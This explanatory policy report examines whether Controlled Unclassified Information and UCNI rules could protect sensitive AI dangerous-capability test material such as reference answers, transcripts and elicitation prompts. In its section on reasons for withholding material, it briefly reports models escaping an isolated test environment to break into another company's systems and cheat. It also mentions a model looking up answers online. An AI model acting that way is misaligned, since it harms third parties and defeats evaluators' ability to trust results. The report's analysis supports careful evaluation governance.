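# Controlled Unclassified Information as a Middle Tier for Sensitive AI Test Material

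## AI test material between public and secret

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. AI companies run these tests before they release a model. Government institutes also run them, including the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers publish some of the results in a model report, also called a system card, and cite them to support claims about how much risk the model poses.

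AI test material means everything that goes into or comes out of testing a chatbot for weapons knowledge: threat descriptions, questions, reference answers, grading rules, prompting methods, transcripts, scores and reports. Some of it is too risky to publish but may not meet the legal test for classification, the system under which the US government protects information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. For other subjects, the United States already has a middle tier of rules that are stricter than publication and looser than classification. The broadest are those for Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), which is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits federal agencies to control. A narrower regime, Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI), restricts unclassified government information about nuclear facilities, materials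 and weapons. Both regimes are older than this kind of testing, and whether either would suit it is an open question.

### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can troubleshoot a failed loaf of bread. The tester describes a dough that doubled in size after two hours in a warm kitchen, was left for four more hours and then collapsed in the oven, and asks what went wrong. A professional baker supplies the reference answer. The dough rose for too long, so the gluten weakened and could no longer hold the gas, and the next loaf should go into the oven when it has nearly doubled. The grading rule gives one point each for the overlong rise, the weakened gluten and a workable remedy. The model replies that the dough rose too long and that two hours would have been enough, which earns two of the three points. The transcript consists of the prompt, the reply and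 any reasoning or web searches along the way. Because a model's answers vary, the tester asks the question several more times, does the same with a hundred other baking questions and reports the average score.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published guidance titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance calls a single question a test item, one attempt at it a trial, and the grading scheme a rubric. A second AI model often does the grading.

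If the kitchen example were set in a virology laboratory, the reference answer would be an expert's fix for a laboratory procedure that fails when beginners try it. The transcripts would be a capable model's attempts at the same fix. Some of those may be better than the expert's, so nobody can know how sensitive a transcript is until the model has written it.

The bread test also leaves out a threat description, which explains who might misuse the model and how. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer written by an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and published by the center, lists what the description and the test should together specify. These are the harmful outcome, the actor and what that actor already has, the bottleneck the model removes, and the obstacles that remain. The bread test leaves out prompting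 methods too. A model that refuses or misreads a question will score low whatever it knows, so testers look for instructions that bring out its real ability, a process they call elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that a tester may have to adjust prompts from run to run to reduce refusals. A file of prompts that worked would also show someone with harmful aims how to get a model to answer dangerous questions.

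### Why testers withhold material

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, argues that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and report what they find. It also warns that the testing could itself spread those capabilities. Later work builds on this argument for caution.

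They worried that somebody else could fine-tune a model on the test questions and answers. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples, and hard questions paired with expert answers are already in a convenient form for it. The person doing this does not need to understand the virology. They also worried about elicitation techniques, especially ones that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find, because a technique that works on one model may work on similar ones.

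A separate danger, which Shevlane and colleagues do not raise in their passage on datasets, is that a human reader might learn something harmful. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for what model reports should disclose about chemical and biological tests, discusses this danger prominently. Its examples of risky content are detailed information on how to acquire such weapons, how to accomplish critical parts of an attack, and specific pathogens where the facts are not widely known. The danger varies greatly between parts of a test, from a bare score, which reveals no technique, to a reference answer, which can contain step-by-step instructions. A question on its own usually reveals little, although a well-chosen set of questions shows which steps experts consider hard, and a threat description may identify those steps explicitly.

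Publishing a test can also ruin it as a measure of ability. If the questions and answers are online, developers may accidentally include them in training data, and the model then recites answers it should have had to work out. Shevlane and colleagues noted that a developer could deliberately train a model to pass, and suggested that testers keep some evaluations private. A model with web access can also look up the answers during the test. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, found this in transcripts from Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges. OpenAI's GPT-5 used a solution from the internet in three instances and its o3 model in one. Those numbers are small, and both models are now old. A more alarming case came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into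 the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to CSIS's summary of OpenAI's preliminary account, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat. Rules about which people may read an answer key would not have covered this case, because the models took the information themselves.

Tests with harmless content can also be protected as CUI, and one federal AI testing programme already uses this middle tier for such subjects. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme, which began in 2026, tests volunteered models on unreleased data about quantum dots, genomics and events in video. NIST (2026) cites training-data contamination as a main reason for keeping the data private. In its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs*, NIST promises to protect submitted data and models as CUI while publishing the results.

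Scores and reports raise a different problem, since they may tell an attacker which model is worth using. Shevlane and colleagues were thinking mostly of governments, and feared that news of a novel offensive capability could spur investment in weapons programmes. They cited the remark that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. This seems a weaker reason to restrict most of today's scores than the others. Companies already advertise their models' scientific ability, and a test score is an uncertain guide to what an attacker could do. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, that found no significant effect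 on completing the multistage work. An attacker who read only the first result would overestimate how much a model could help. The reason is stronger when a report names the particular step at which a model outperforms experts.

Companies also have a commercial motive to limit what they share. Results shared before a release can tip off competitors, and Shevlane and colleagues feared that a rival who learned it was behind would cut corners on safety to catch up. The concern is legitimate, but a company would also benefit if a security label hid a poor test or an embarrassing score.

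Some reasons for secrecy also last longer than others. An answer key needs protection from contamination only while the test is in use, and tests fall out of use quickly once all the strong models score near the top. A high score is no longer notable once every rival model can match it. A working method for making a pathogen more dangerous may stay sensitive for decades.

### The case for openness

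The usual scientific argument against restricting test material is that other people can trust a measurement when they can repeat it, and a field improves when outsiders find its mistakes. AI evaluation is a young field and badly needs that scrutiny. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the January 2026 announcement of its draft guidance, described practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

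McCaslin and colleagues found that model reports often leave out basic facts about method. For example, OpenAI changed the questions in ProtocolQA, a published benchmark about laboratory protocols, from multiple choice to open-ended for the o3 model report. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers who knew the published version could no longer interpret a score unless OpenAI documented the changes. Their reporting standard, STREAM, has 28 criteria meant to close such gaps, including how many questions the model answered, who wrote the grading criteria, how well human graders agreed and what score would count as evidence that a capability is absent. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the standard to three reports from the spring of 2025, on the reasoning that fuller disclosure lets a wider range of experts suggest improvements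 to the tests. A report with full marks on STREAM could still describe a bad test, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, but it would give readers enough information to see that the test was bad.

Many of the worst faults show up only in transcripts. A model may have refused a question it could have answered, misread the instructions or found a loophole in the grading, and none of this shows up in an average score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore urges testers to read transcripts, especially those of failed or odd runs. Outside critics of a biological test need the transcripts too, but these are among the parts that nobody wants to publish, for security reasons.

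Both camps cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars. Shevlane and colleagues use the case to show what happens when a company builds its product to pass a test, which is a reason to keep some tests private. McCaslin and colleagues use it, along with the tobacco industry and Merck's handling of data on its painkiller Vioxx, to show why nobody should take a company's safety claims on trust. Both readings are fair, because a developer should not know the test questions in advance and someone other than the developer should be able to check them. These requirements conflict only if publishing the questions is the only way to let anyone else check them.

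McCaslin and colleagues propose two ways around that. The first is to print a sample question in the report with the dangerous words blacked out. Their invented example asks for a protocol to enhance an unnamed characteristic of an unnamed pathogen, and replaces about 600 words of the answer with a note giving the length of the missing passage. Readers can see how demanding the test is but cannot judge whether the answer is right. To address this, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the sensitive details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for them in the published report. The handling rules matter in practice at this point because the independent party has a copy of the dangerous material and needs to know what it may do with it.

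### What classification would require

The strictest way to protect AI test material is to classify it. Under Executive Order 13526, signed by President Obama in 2009, an authorised official may classify information if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security and the official can identify or describe the damage. The level depends on the expected harm: Confidential for "damage", Secret for "serious damage" and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". The information must also fall within a listed subject, such as weapons of mass destruction, and the government must own it, control it or have had it produced. To read it, a person must sign a nondisclosure agreement and hold a clearance, which is an official finding of trustworthiness made after a background investigation. The person must also have a need to know, meaning that an official duty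 requires this particular information.

The system suits a test that the government writes and runs for itself. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The process is meant to set the threshold at which a model comes under a framework for early government access. The framework is voluntary for developers (Federal News Network, *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, 2026).

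Classification is poorly suited to tests that companies and universities write. The order generally doesn't cover a question set that a company wrote with its own money and never gave to the government. (Nuclear weapons design is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act has its own secrecy rules.) If the government did take control of the set and classify it, the company would need cleared staff. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, while AI laboratories and university departments recruit from around the world. Transcripts that repeat classified content would also be classified, and each run would produce thousands of them. The model would have to run on approved computers instead of the company's usual cloud. A federal committee that the White House re-established in June can issue binding security directives for systems that handle classified information (Hernandez, 2026, *Trump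 signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems*). A doctoral student could not publish the work. Perhaps worst of all, the engineers best placed to fix a dangerous model might not be allowed to read the evidence of the danger.

Classified material also tends to stay classified. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* describes overclassification as rampant and the declassification system as broken. Classification is therefore a poor match for a benchmark that stays useful for perhaps a year or two.

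### Six questions for any set of rules

Many arrangements are possible between a classified vault and a public website. For example, testers can share a restricted benchmark under a private agreement, without any government label. These arrangements differ on six questions.

1. Who may designate the material? The people who wrote a test know best what is in it, but they also have the most to gain from hiding its faults.
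2. By what test? A rule that asks about harm to national security would catch a dangerous reference answer and miss a harmless answer key that publication would spoil.
3. Who gets access? Outside checkers need it if anyone is to correct a bad test, and some of the best work for foreign institutes or hold foreign passports.
4. Who is bound? A rule may reach only federal employees, or also contractors and anyone who has signed an agreement, or every person who comes to hold the material.
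5. How does control end? It may lapse on a fixed date, at an official's decision or when the information becomes public by another route, and without some such provision a retired test stays locked up for no reason.
6. What happens when someone breaks the rules? For classified information the answer runs from a reprimand through loss of clearance to prison. A researcher who breaches a private agreement may face a lawsuit, or may only lose access to the next test.

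## The rules of Controlled Unclassified Information

President Obama created the CUI programme in 2010 through Executive Order 13556, published in the Federal Register as *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010). Federal agencies had been inventing their own markings for unclassified documents, such as "Sensitive But Unclassified", and often kept the policies behind them from the public. The order described the result as an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" and replaced it with a single list of categories for the whole executive branch. The detailed rules followed in 2016 as Part 2002 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016). The National Archives runs the programme through its Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which also oversees classification.

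Agencies may now restrict unclassified information only in the ways the programme allows. An agency that writes a dangerous AI test therefore cannot label it "sensitive" and restrict access to it on its own judgment, because someone must first find a law that covers it.

### From a legal authority to a marked page

Suppose an engineer at the Census Bureau finds a flaw in the commercial software that stores survey responses. She writes a report on how an intruder could exploit the flaw and includes a screenshot of one household's answers.

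She can label the report only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to control this kind of information or specifically permits them to. A section of the federal information security statute provides that authority for the flaw, and the census law provides it for the household's answers.

The CUI Registry, a public list of everything that may be treated as CUI, must also contain a category based on that authority. The National Archives lists about 125 categories, from Ammonium Nitrate to Witness Protection, and the engineer finds two that fit: Information Systems Vulnerability Information and US Census. ISOO approves the categories but has little power to reject one, because under the 2010 order it may not reject unclassified information that the law already requires agencies to control.

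The engineer then designates the report, which means she decides that it falls into those categories. Ordinary staff can do this if their agency permits it, whereas only specially authorised officials can make an original decision to classify. Anyone who significantly doubts that information qualifies must leave it undesignated. The rule also forbids marking information as CUI to hide illegality, negligence or incompetence, or to prevent embarrassment. That would cover an agency trying to hide a badly designed AI test, although somebody who had seen the test would have to complain.

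She then puts the same banner at the top of each page that contains CUI and names the responsible agency on the first page. Where feasible, she adds a date or event that will end the controls. Any holder of the report must be able to foresee and verify the event, so she could write "when the software vendor announces a fix" but not "when the danger has passed." She may also mark individual paragraphs to show that the description of the flaw is controlled and the introduction is not. If she forgets the markings, the report is still CUI and the handling rules still apply.

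Those rules are fairly light for paper copies. Outside a controlled area, staff must keep the report in their direct control or behind at least one physical barrier, such as a locked drawer, and take care that nobody overhears them discussing it. They may send it by ordinary post, in an envelope with no CUI marking on the outside. The rules for computers that hold CUI are much stricter.

### Reading the banner

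The top of each controlled page in the engineer's report might read:

**CUI//SP-CENS/ISVI//FED ONLY**

"CUI" is the control marking, and for many documents it is the whole banner. The designator may write "CONTROLLED" instead. A double slash separates the control marking from the categories, and ISOO's (2021) marking class teaches that a single slash separates one category from the next. The prefix "SP-" shows that a category is CUI Specified, as in "SP-CENS" for census information. CUI Basic categories, such as "ISVI" for information systems vulnerability information, have no prefix. A limited dissemination control, which narrows who may receive the document, follows another double slash. "FED ONLY" restricts the document to executive-branch employees and US military personnel.

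A category is CUI Basic if the law behind it lets agencies control the information without prescribing how, in which case the default rules apply. It is CUI Specified if the law sets particular handling rules. Those rules come first, and the Basic rules fill any gaps. For example, only people with "special sworn status" may receive census answers, and only for statistical purposes, according to the change log in the National Archives' *CUI Registry*.

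CUI Specified does not rank above CUI Basic in the way that Secret ranks above Confidential. The Department of Commerce's *Basic CUI User Awareness Training* (2026) states that Specified is "NOT" a higher level and is "simply different". Some Specified rules are stricter than the defaults, while others only differ from them.

The software vendor needs to know about the flaw but should not see a household's census answers, so the engineer would remove the screenshot before sharing the report. The shorter version could carry just "CUI", or "CUI//ISVI//FEDCON" if the agency wanted to limit it to federal employees and contractors.

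The same distinction would apply to an AI test. If Congress wanted particular safeguards, such as a rule that graders read the answers only on computers disconnected from the internet, it could write them into a statute, and the material would then be CUI Specified. Without such a law, any test that qualified as CUI would normally get the default rules, and agencies have only limited room to demand more from outsiders.

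### Who may receive CUI

Access to CUI depends on a "lawful government purpose". The rule defines this as any activity that the US government authorises or recognises as within its own legal authority or that of bodies outside the executive branch, such as local police. An agency should share CUI when doing so furthers such a purpose, complies with the law that established the CUI category and breaks no other restriction.

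The standard for sharing Controlled Unclassified Information is looser than the need-to-know standard for classified information, which requires that a person's official duties call for the document. Sharing only has to help with a recognised activity, and the rule tells agencies to encourage access when it would. The default rules require no clearance. If an agency asked a university virologist to check the answers in a biological test, she would probably qualify even if government scientists could have done the job.

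An uninvited critic is in a weaker position than a reviewer the agency wants. Her review might greatly benefit the public, but the agency would have to accept that giving her the test furthered a lawful government purpose. Under this standard, an agency can easily share the test with reviewers it wants, but those it would rather avoid have little help in getting access.

Agencies can narrow access further with the limited dissemination controls listed in the National Archives' *CUI Registry*. Only the agency that designated the information may apply these controls or approve their use.

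| Marking | Effect |
|---|---|
| NOFORN | No foreign governments, foreign or international organisations, or people who are not US citizens |
| FED ONLY | Executive-branch employees and US military personnel only |
| FEDCON | The same people, plus federal contractors who need the information for their contract |
| NOCON | No federal contractors, though state, local and tribal employees may receive it |
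| DL ONLY | Only the people and organisations on an attached list |
| REL TO USA, [list] | Agency has approved release to the listed countries or international organisations |
| DISPLAY ONLY USA, [list] | Listed foreign recipients may view the information but may not keep a copy |
| RELIDO | A designated disclosure official may decide on further sharing of intelligence material; only certain intelligence agencies may use this marking |
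| Attorney-Client | Stays with the lawyer, the lawyer's agents and the client unless the agency's decision-makers waive the protection |
| Attorney-WP | Protects a lawyer's working material unless the supervising lawyer permits release |

NOFORN would be a poor choice for most AI tests because it would exclude every AI company employee who is not a US citizen, including permanent residents who may have built the model. "REL TO USA, GBR" would let an agency share a test with the British government. DL ONLY looks most useful for outside review, because the agency can list a few trusted experts regardless of their employer or nationality. The list cannot override a restriction in the law, so a foreign reviewer might still be barred from export-controlled material.

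The rule does not directly bind people outside the executive branch. It applies to them through contracts, grants, licences and other agreements, in which they promise to follow the CUI rules and report any breach. If an agency's mission requires it to share CUI with an outside body and no agreement is possible, the agency must tell the recipient that the government "strongly encourages" it to protect the information, but this request is not binding.

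Penalties are also modest. The rule creates no general fine or prison sentence for mishandling CUI. Agency heads can discipline their staff where they already have the power to do so, and the law on which a category is based may set its own penalties. The Registry lists none for vulnerability information. A contractor who leaked the engineer's report might face a claim for breach of contract, but the CUI marking would not by itself make the leak a crime.

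### Challenges, leaks and decontrol

If the vendor finds the flaw described on a public website and concludes that the report should no longer be CUI, it can challenge the designation. The agency must acknowledge the challenge, give a timetable, let the vendor explain its reasons and name the official who will decide. Authorised holders can challenge anonymously, and the agency must protect challengers from retribution. The vendor should keep protecting the report until it has an answer. If it disagrees with the answer, it can take the dispute to ISOO. The parties can appeal ISOO's decision to the President through the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies.

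Agencies should remove controls, or "decontrol" information, as soon as practicable once it no longer needs them. Decontrol can happen automatically on the date or event given in the marking, or when the agency publishes the information. An official can also decide to decontrol information, for example after a request from someone who holds the document. Decontrol lifts the handling rules but does not authorise anyone to publish the information, which the agency decides separately.

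CUI stays controlled after a leak. If someone posted a CUI answer key online, agency staff would still have to protect their own copies. This makes some sense for pathogen information, since releasing an official copy would confirm that the leaked one is genuine. It makes less sense for harmless questions that an agency kept private only to stop models from training on them, because models can already train on the leaked copy. An official could decontrol those questions, but the rule forbids doing so to conceal a leak or escape responsibility for it.

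### Requests under the Freedom of Information Act

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, which must release them unless one of the act's exemptions applies. A CUI marking does not change this duty. If a journalist asked for the engineer's report, the agency would have to decide from the report's contents, not its marking, whether an exemption applied. An agency also may not cite FOIA as its authority for designating information as CUI, so a FOIA exemption does not by itself make information CUI.

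The CUI rules and FOIA will still lead to the same result in many cases, because a separate statute that exempts information from disclosure can also serve as the legal authority for a CUI category. When they don't, an agency may have to release a document to one requester but keep protecting its own copy, because an individual FOIA release does not automatically count as a public release. The agency must do this even though the requester is not subject to the CUI rules and could post the document online.

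FOIA exempts classified information and confidential commercial information, but it does not exempt unclassified information just because the information is dangerous. This is a serious gap for a government-written biology test. A CUI marking would remind the agency to handle the test carefully, but it could not guarantee that the test stayed private.

A CUI marking does not affect legal protections for whistleblowers. Agencies do not need a written agreement to give CUI to Congress, the courts or the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

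### The same test from three authors

AI test material can lack the legal authority that every CUI category needs. It can also fail the other part of the definition, which requires that the executive branch made or holds the information, or that somebody else made or holds it on the executive branch's behalf.

The legal authority can be worded fairly loosely. It is enough, for instance, that an agency "may" release certain information or "is responsible for protecting" it. But an agency's general power to make decisions or assess risks does not count. The head of an agency could correctly conclude that the answers to a set of virology questions would help a terrorist and still have no right to call the questions CUI.

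Take such a set of virology questions, with expert answers, and change only who wrote it.

If an agency wrote the test, the link to the government is clear, but the agency still needs a category and a supporting law. Without them, the test is what the rule calls uncontrolled unclassified information. The agency does not have to publish it on its own initiative and must still follow the general rules on computer security, but it may not create special restrictions on who can read it. Its remaining option would be to classify the test, if the test qualified.

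Test questions that a company writes under a federal contract can be CUI on the same terms, because the company creates them for the government. The contract should state which of the company's work the rules cover. It is less clear how the rules apply to questions the company wrote earlier for its own purposes. The company's original file does not become government information when the contract begins, but the copy it delivers to the agency may be CUI. The company and the agency would do well to settle how these questions will be treated before the work starts.

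A test that an AI company writes for itself and keeps on its own systems is not CUI, however dangerous it may be, because the definition expressly excludes such information. The company may publish the test, sell it or keep it private, subject to other applicable laws. If it gives a copy to a government tester, the agency's copy can become CUI, but the company's original stays outside the programme. The agency would then have to protect a document that the company could still publish.

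An agency may also send a CUI question set to an AI company, which runs it on its own model. The questions came from an agency, so the exclusion for private information does not cover them, and transcripts that repeat them also contain CUI. The status of the model's answers is less clear. If the company ran the test at the agency's request and for the agency's use, the answers were probably created for the government. If the company ran the questions again for its own research, it could argue that any new technical content in the answers belonged to it alone. The rule dates from 2016, and its drafters were thinking of people who restate one document in another. An agreement between the agency and the company would need to cover transcripts explicitly.

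### Which categories could cover an AI test?

The Registry has no category for AI models or their evaluation, and no category name refers to pathogens or biological weapons. An agency would have to fit its test into a category written for another purpose.

Export Controlled is the most promising category for technical answers. The DoD CUI Program's *Export Controlled* page, part of the Defense Department's version of the Registry, applies the category to unclassified technology, software and other information whose export could harm US interests. An older list, the National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)*, includes sensitive nuclear technology and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, among its examples. A reference answer that explained how to make a controlled item might well qualify, but a question about a common laboratory mistake probably would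 not. Export rules also generally do not cover information that is already public. An agency would have to check the set item by item, and might end up controlling, say, eight answers out of a hundred.

A CUI category extends no further than the authority behind it. The only authority for a neighbouring category, Export Controlled Research, is a single paragraph of the export regulations, so the category is narrower than its description on the National Archives' *CUI Category* page. That page describes it as relating to systematic investigation that aims to establish facts and reach new conclusions, which would cover most of science.

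The obvious category for hacking tests is Information Systems Vulnerability Information, which covered the census engineer's report. The National Archives' *CUI Category* entry defines it as information that could harm information systems if it were not protected. A transcript in which a model discovers an unpatched flaw in a federal network would fit well, but a practice puzzle on an invented network would fit badly because the flaw exists nowhere else. Prompting methods fall in between. A prompt that defeats the safeguards of a chatbot inside a federal agency is arguably a vulnerability in a federal system. It is harder to say this of a prompt that gets a company's public chatbot to explain how to grow a virus, because the danger is to people rather than to the computer.

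General Proprietary Business Information covers the widest range of material from companies. The National Archives' *CUI Category* entry describes it as including trade secrets, product research and the performance specifications of existing and future products. An unreleased model's scores could qualify, and so could a private question set that its owner had given to a government tester. The category would also suit the models and data that NIST has promised to protect as CUI in its testing programme. However, it protects commercial interests that a company can give up, so it would not stop a company from publishing a dangerous test that it owned. It also does not protect a test that the government wrote itself.

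Nuclear subjects have the best coverage. The General Nuclear category covers reactors, nuclear materials and their security, and the National Archives' *CUI Registry* lists one Specified authority and several Basic ones for it. UCNI is a separate category with its own statute. A test about nuclear security could therefore fall under several categories, while an equally dangerous test about influenza may not fall under any.

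The government could fill the gap by creating a category for AI evaluations. A regulation or a government-wide policy can serve as the authority for a category, so an act of Congress may not be needed. The Registry already relies on such documents. For example, one authority for its Emergency Management category is a federal directive on keeping agencies running in a crisis. A category can also start as provisional, as nine did when the National Archives added them in 2018.

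An agency that wanted a new category would send the proposed authority to ISOO through its senior CUI official. That authority would be hard to draft. A policy that covered all "dangerous AI test material" would tempt agencies to hide ordinary scores and embarrassing failures. Limiting the policy to reference answers and transcripts with specific weapons information would be safer, but harmless questions that testers keep private only to prevent contamination would fall outside it and need a separate justification.

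### The notices of September 2026

On September 2, 2026, ISOO issued two notices that restate agencies' duties and add to them. Notice 2026-07 (ISOO, 2026) requires agencies to include a specific decontrol date or event "with all CUI", while the 2016 rule requires this only "where feasible". A notice cannot amend a regulation, so an agency with a good reason for leaving out the date or event could probably still rely on the older wording. For AI tests, the stricter version is welcome and easy to follow. An agency could mark a question set for decontrol on a fixed date two years away, or when it announces that it has retired the test. It could not use an event such as "when the test is no longer difficult for models", because holders would disagree about whether that had happened.

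Under the rule, an agency must reply to anyone who challenges a CUI designation. The notice also requires the agency to send its decision to all authorised holders, in its own offices and at other agencies. If a reviewer showed that half the answers in a biology test came from a textbook, every office with a copy should learn that those answers were no longer CUI.

Contractors should also get clearer instructions. When a contract involves access to CUI, the agency must tell the main contractor which government material is CUI and how to identify CUI among the documents the contractor produces. The guidance must also cover training, access, marking, challenges, decontrol and penalties, among other things. This helps anyone hired to write or run an AI test, since most of the sensitive material would be created after the contract was signed. The system may also become more uniform. According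 to the National Law Review, the council that writes federal purchasing rules proposed an updated CUI rule in June 2026, with standard contract wording.

In Notice 2026-08, ISOO (2026) recognises three kinds of waiver, which let an agency set aside some CUI requirements. Under the first, an agency may skip markings on new CUI if they would be excessively burdensome. Under the second, it may leave old labels on a large store of existing documents. Both apply only while the material stays inside the agency. The third is for emergencies such as a pandemic, a fire or a major computer failure, and it can still apply when the agency shares the information outside. Inconvenience does not justify an emergency waiver.

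Agencies must send each waiver to ISOO within 30 days of the circumstances that made it necessary. If ISOO finds that a waiver breaks the rules, the agency has 60 days to change or withdraw it. ISOO will keep a public collection of all waivers on its website. In its summary of the notices, ISOO (2026) says the waiver notice "reiterates and clarifies" existing requirements. The law firm Clark Hill, in *New ISOO Notices Raise the Bar for CUI Compliance* (2026), considers it a substantial tightening. Clark Hill has the stronger argument because, although the three kinds of waiver are old, the 2016 rule contains neither the 30-day deadline nor the public collection.

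An agency with too many AI evaluation transcripts to mark file by file may not need a marking waiver, because the rule already lets it warn users in another obvious way, such as a notice on the login screen. A waiver also cannot supply a missing legal authority, so it would not help an agency whose test fits no category.

Both notices are based on the 2010 order and the 2016 rule. ISOO lists one later CUI notice, dated November 4, 2026, on how agencies report appointing their CUI officials.

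## Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information

Congress created a middle tier by statute for information about nuclear weapons and the plants that make them. Section 148 of the Atomic Energy Act, codified as *Dissemination of unclassified information* (2021), requires the Secretary of Energy to prohibit the unauthorised dissemination of certain unclassified information about them. Congress passed it in December 1981, amid growing concern about terrorist attacks on government nuclear sites. Much of what an attacker would want was already classified, but the government could not classify the rest "for operational or legal reasons", according to the Department of Energy's proposal to revise the rules, *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2007). Congress had given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a similar power over commercial nuclear plants in 1980.

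The department's detailed rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations as Part 1017, *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*. They are firmer than the general CUI rules about who decides, whether outsiders are bound, and whether the government can refuse a FOIA request, but they cover only a small set of nuclear facts.

### A question drawn from a security plan

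Suppose an Energy Department employee is testing whether an AI model could help a thief plan a raid on a government plant that builds weapons from plutonium. She writes a question that describes part of the plant's unpublished security plan and asks the model to find the weakest point. The reference answer comes from the plant's security assessment.

Her material is UCNI only if it meets five criteria. First, it must be "Government information", which Part 1017 defines as any fact or concept that the executive branch owns, controls or has had produced. Facts from the department's security plan clearly qualify, even if the department gives them to a company. Second, the material must concern atomic energy defence programmes, meaning government activities and facilities that can make or maintain nuclear weapons, or can handle nuclear material for weapons and military reactors.

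Within those programmes, three subjects are eligible:

- the design of production facilities, which make plutonium or enriched uranium, and of utilization facilities, which use them
- security measures that physically protect those facilities, or nuclear material inside them or in transit
- the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons and their components, if the government once classified the information as Restricted Data (the Atomic Energy Act's own secrecy category) and later declassified it

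Whether a question could be UCNI can depend on the site it concerns. The Department of Energy gives the Pantex Plant, which makes weapons from nuclear material, as an example of a utilization facility, so the employee's question could be UCNI if it concerned Pantex. The Kansas City Plant is not a utilization facility because it makes electronic and mechanical parts. The Yucca Mountain waste repository is not one either, because storing nuclear material is not using it, so an equally detailed question about the guards there could not be UCNI.

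The fourth criterion, the adverse effect test, requires that releasing the information "could reasonably be expected to result in a significant adverse effect" on public health and safety or on national defence and security. The release must have this effect by "significantly increasing the likelihood" that someone illegally makes a nuclear weapon, or that someone steals, diverts or sabotages nuclear material, equipment or facilities. Under section 148, the Secretary may estimate how likely those events would be if the information had never been available. A dangerous-capability evaluation similarly compares what a person can do with the model and without it.

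In this example, the reference answer would very probably pass because it tells a thief where to break in. The question might pass if it repeated enough of the plan. A score alone would probably fail, because knowing that a model found eight of ten weak points does not help anyone find them.

This is a strict test for unclassified information. When the department revised the rules, a commenter said the test seemed to describe information that the department could classify anyway, and suggested deleting "significant". The department refused because Congress had set the standard, as it explained in the final rule, *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (Federal Register, 2008). The commenter had a point, because although a strict test prevents overuse, it leaves little room between UCNI and classified information.

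Finally, the information must not be exempt. The exemptions cover radiation exposure data and other personal health information, the transport of low-level radioactive waste, and security information that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already controls. They also cover basic science, which Part 1017 defines as the results of research aimed at fundamental understanding rather than practical use. A question about why some atomic nuclei split more easily than others would therefore be exempt, even if it came from a weapons laboratory.

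Part 1017 also prohibits using the UCNI label to conceal a violation of law, inefficiency or an administrative error, to spare a person or organisation embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that does not qualify. If the model found a gap that existed because managers had neglected the fence, the department could still control a description of the gap that met the criteria, but it could not use the label to hide the neglect.

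### The reviewing official

The employee cannot designate the question herself. If she thinks it may contain UCNI, she must send it to a Reviewing Official before she finalises it, files it or sends it outside her organisation. If the official works elsewhere, she marks the front "Protect as UCNI Pending Review".

The official first checks whether the document is already public, for example in a library or through an ordinary internet search. A public document cannot be UCNI, but the same facts in an unpublished document may be. The official then looks the subject up in written guidance, which records what the Department of Energy has already decided is UCNI. The director of the department's Office of Classification makes those decisions, according to its archived page *Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI)*. For information that belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration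 (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, the director coordinates with an NNSA official.

The Department of Energy's internal order *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2010) requires Reviewing Officials to know their subject, complete a course and pass a practical examination. Their authority covers only named subjects and particular groups of documents, and they cannot delegate it. It lasts at most three years, after which they must pass another examination. If the guidance is unclear or does not cover a document, the official refers the document upward, and everyone protects it as UCNI until somebody decides. Offices must assess their own programmes every two years, partly by checking a random sample of documents for wrong decisions.

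Under the general CUI programme, by contrast, ordinary staff can make the decision, as UCOR, an Energy Department contractor, tells its employees.

Written guidance would suit AI tests in some ways. The department could decide in advance that a reference answer identifying a gap in a plant's defences is UCNI and that an average score is not. Testers would then get consistent decisions, and the front of each document would show the official's name, the date and the guidance used, so a critic would know whose decision to question. But a model may produce an answer that the guidance's writers didn't foresee, and one test can generate thousands of transcripts, so a few trained officials could easily fall behind. The order requires a review of guidance at least every five years, which is slow for AI models, although an office must revise its guidance sooner if it goes out of date.

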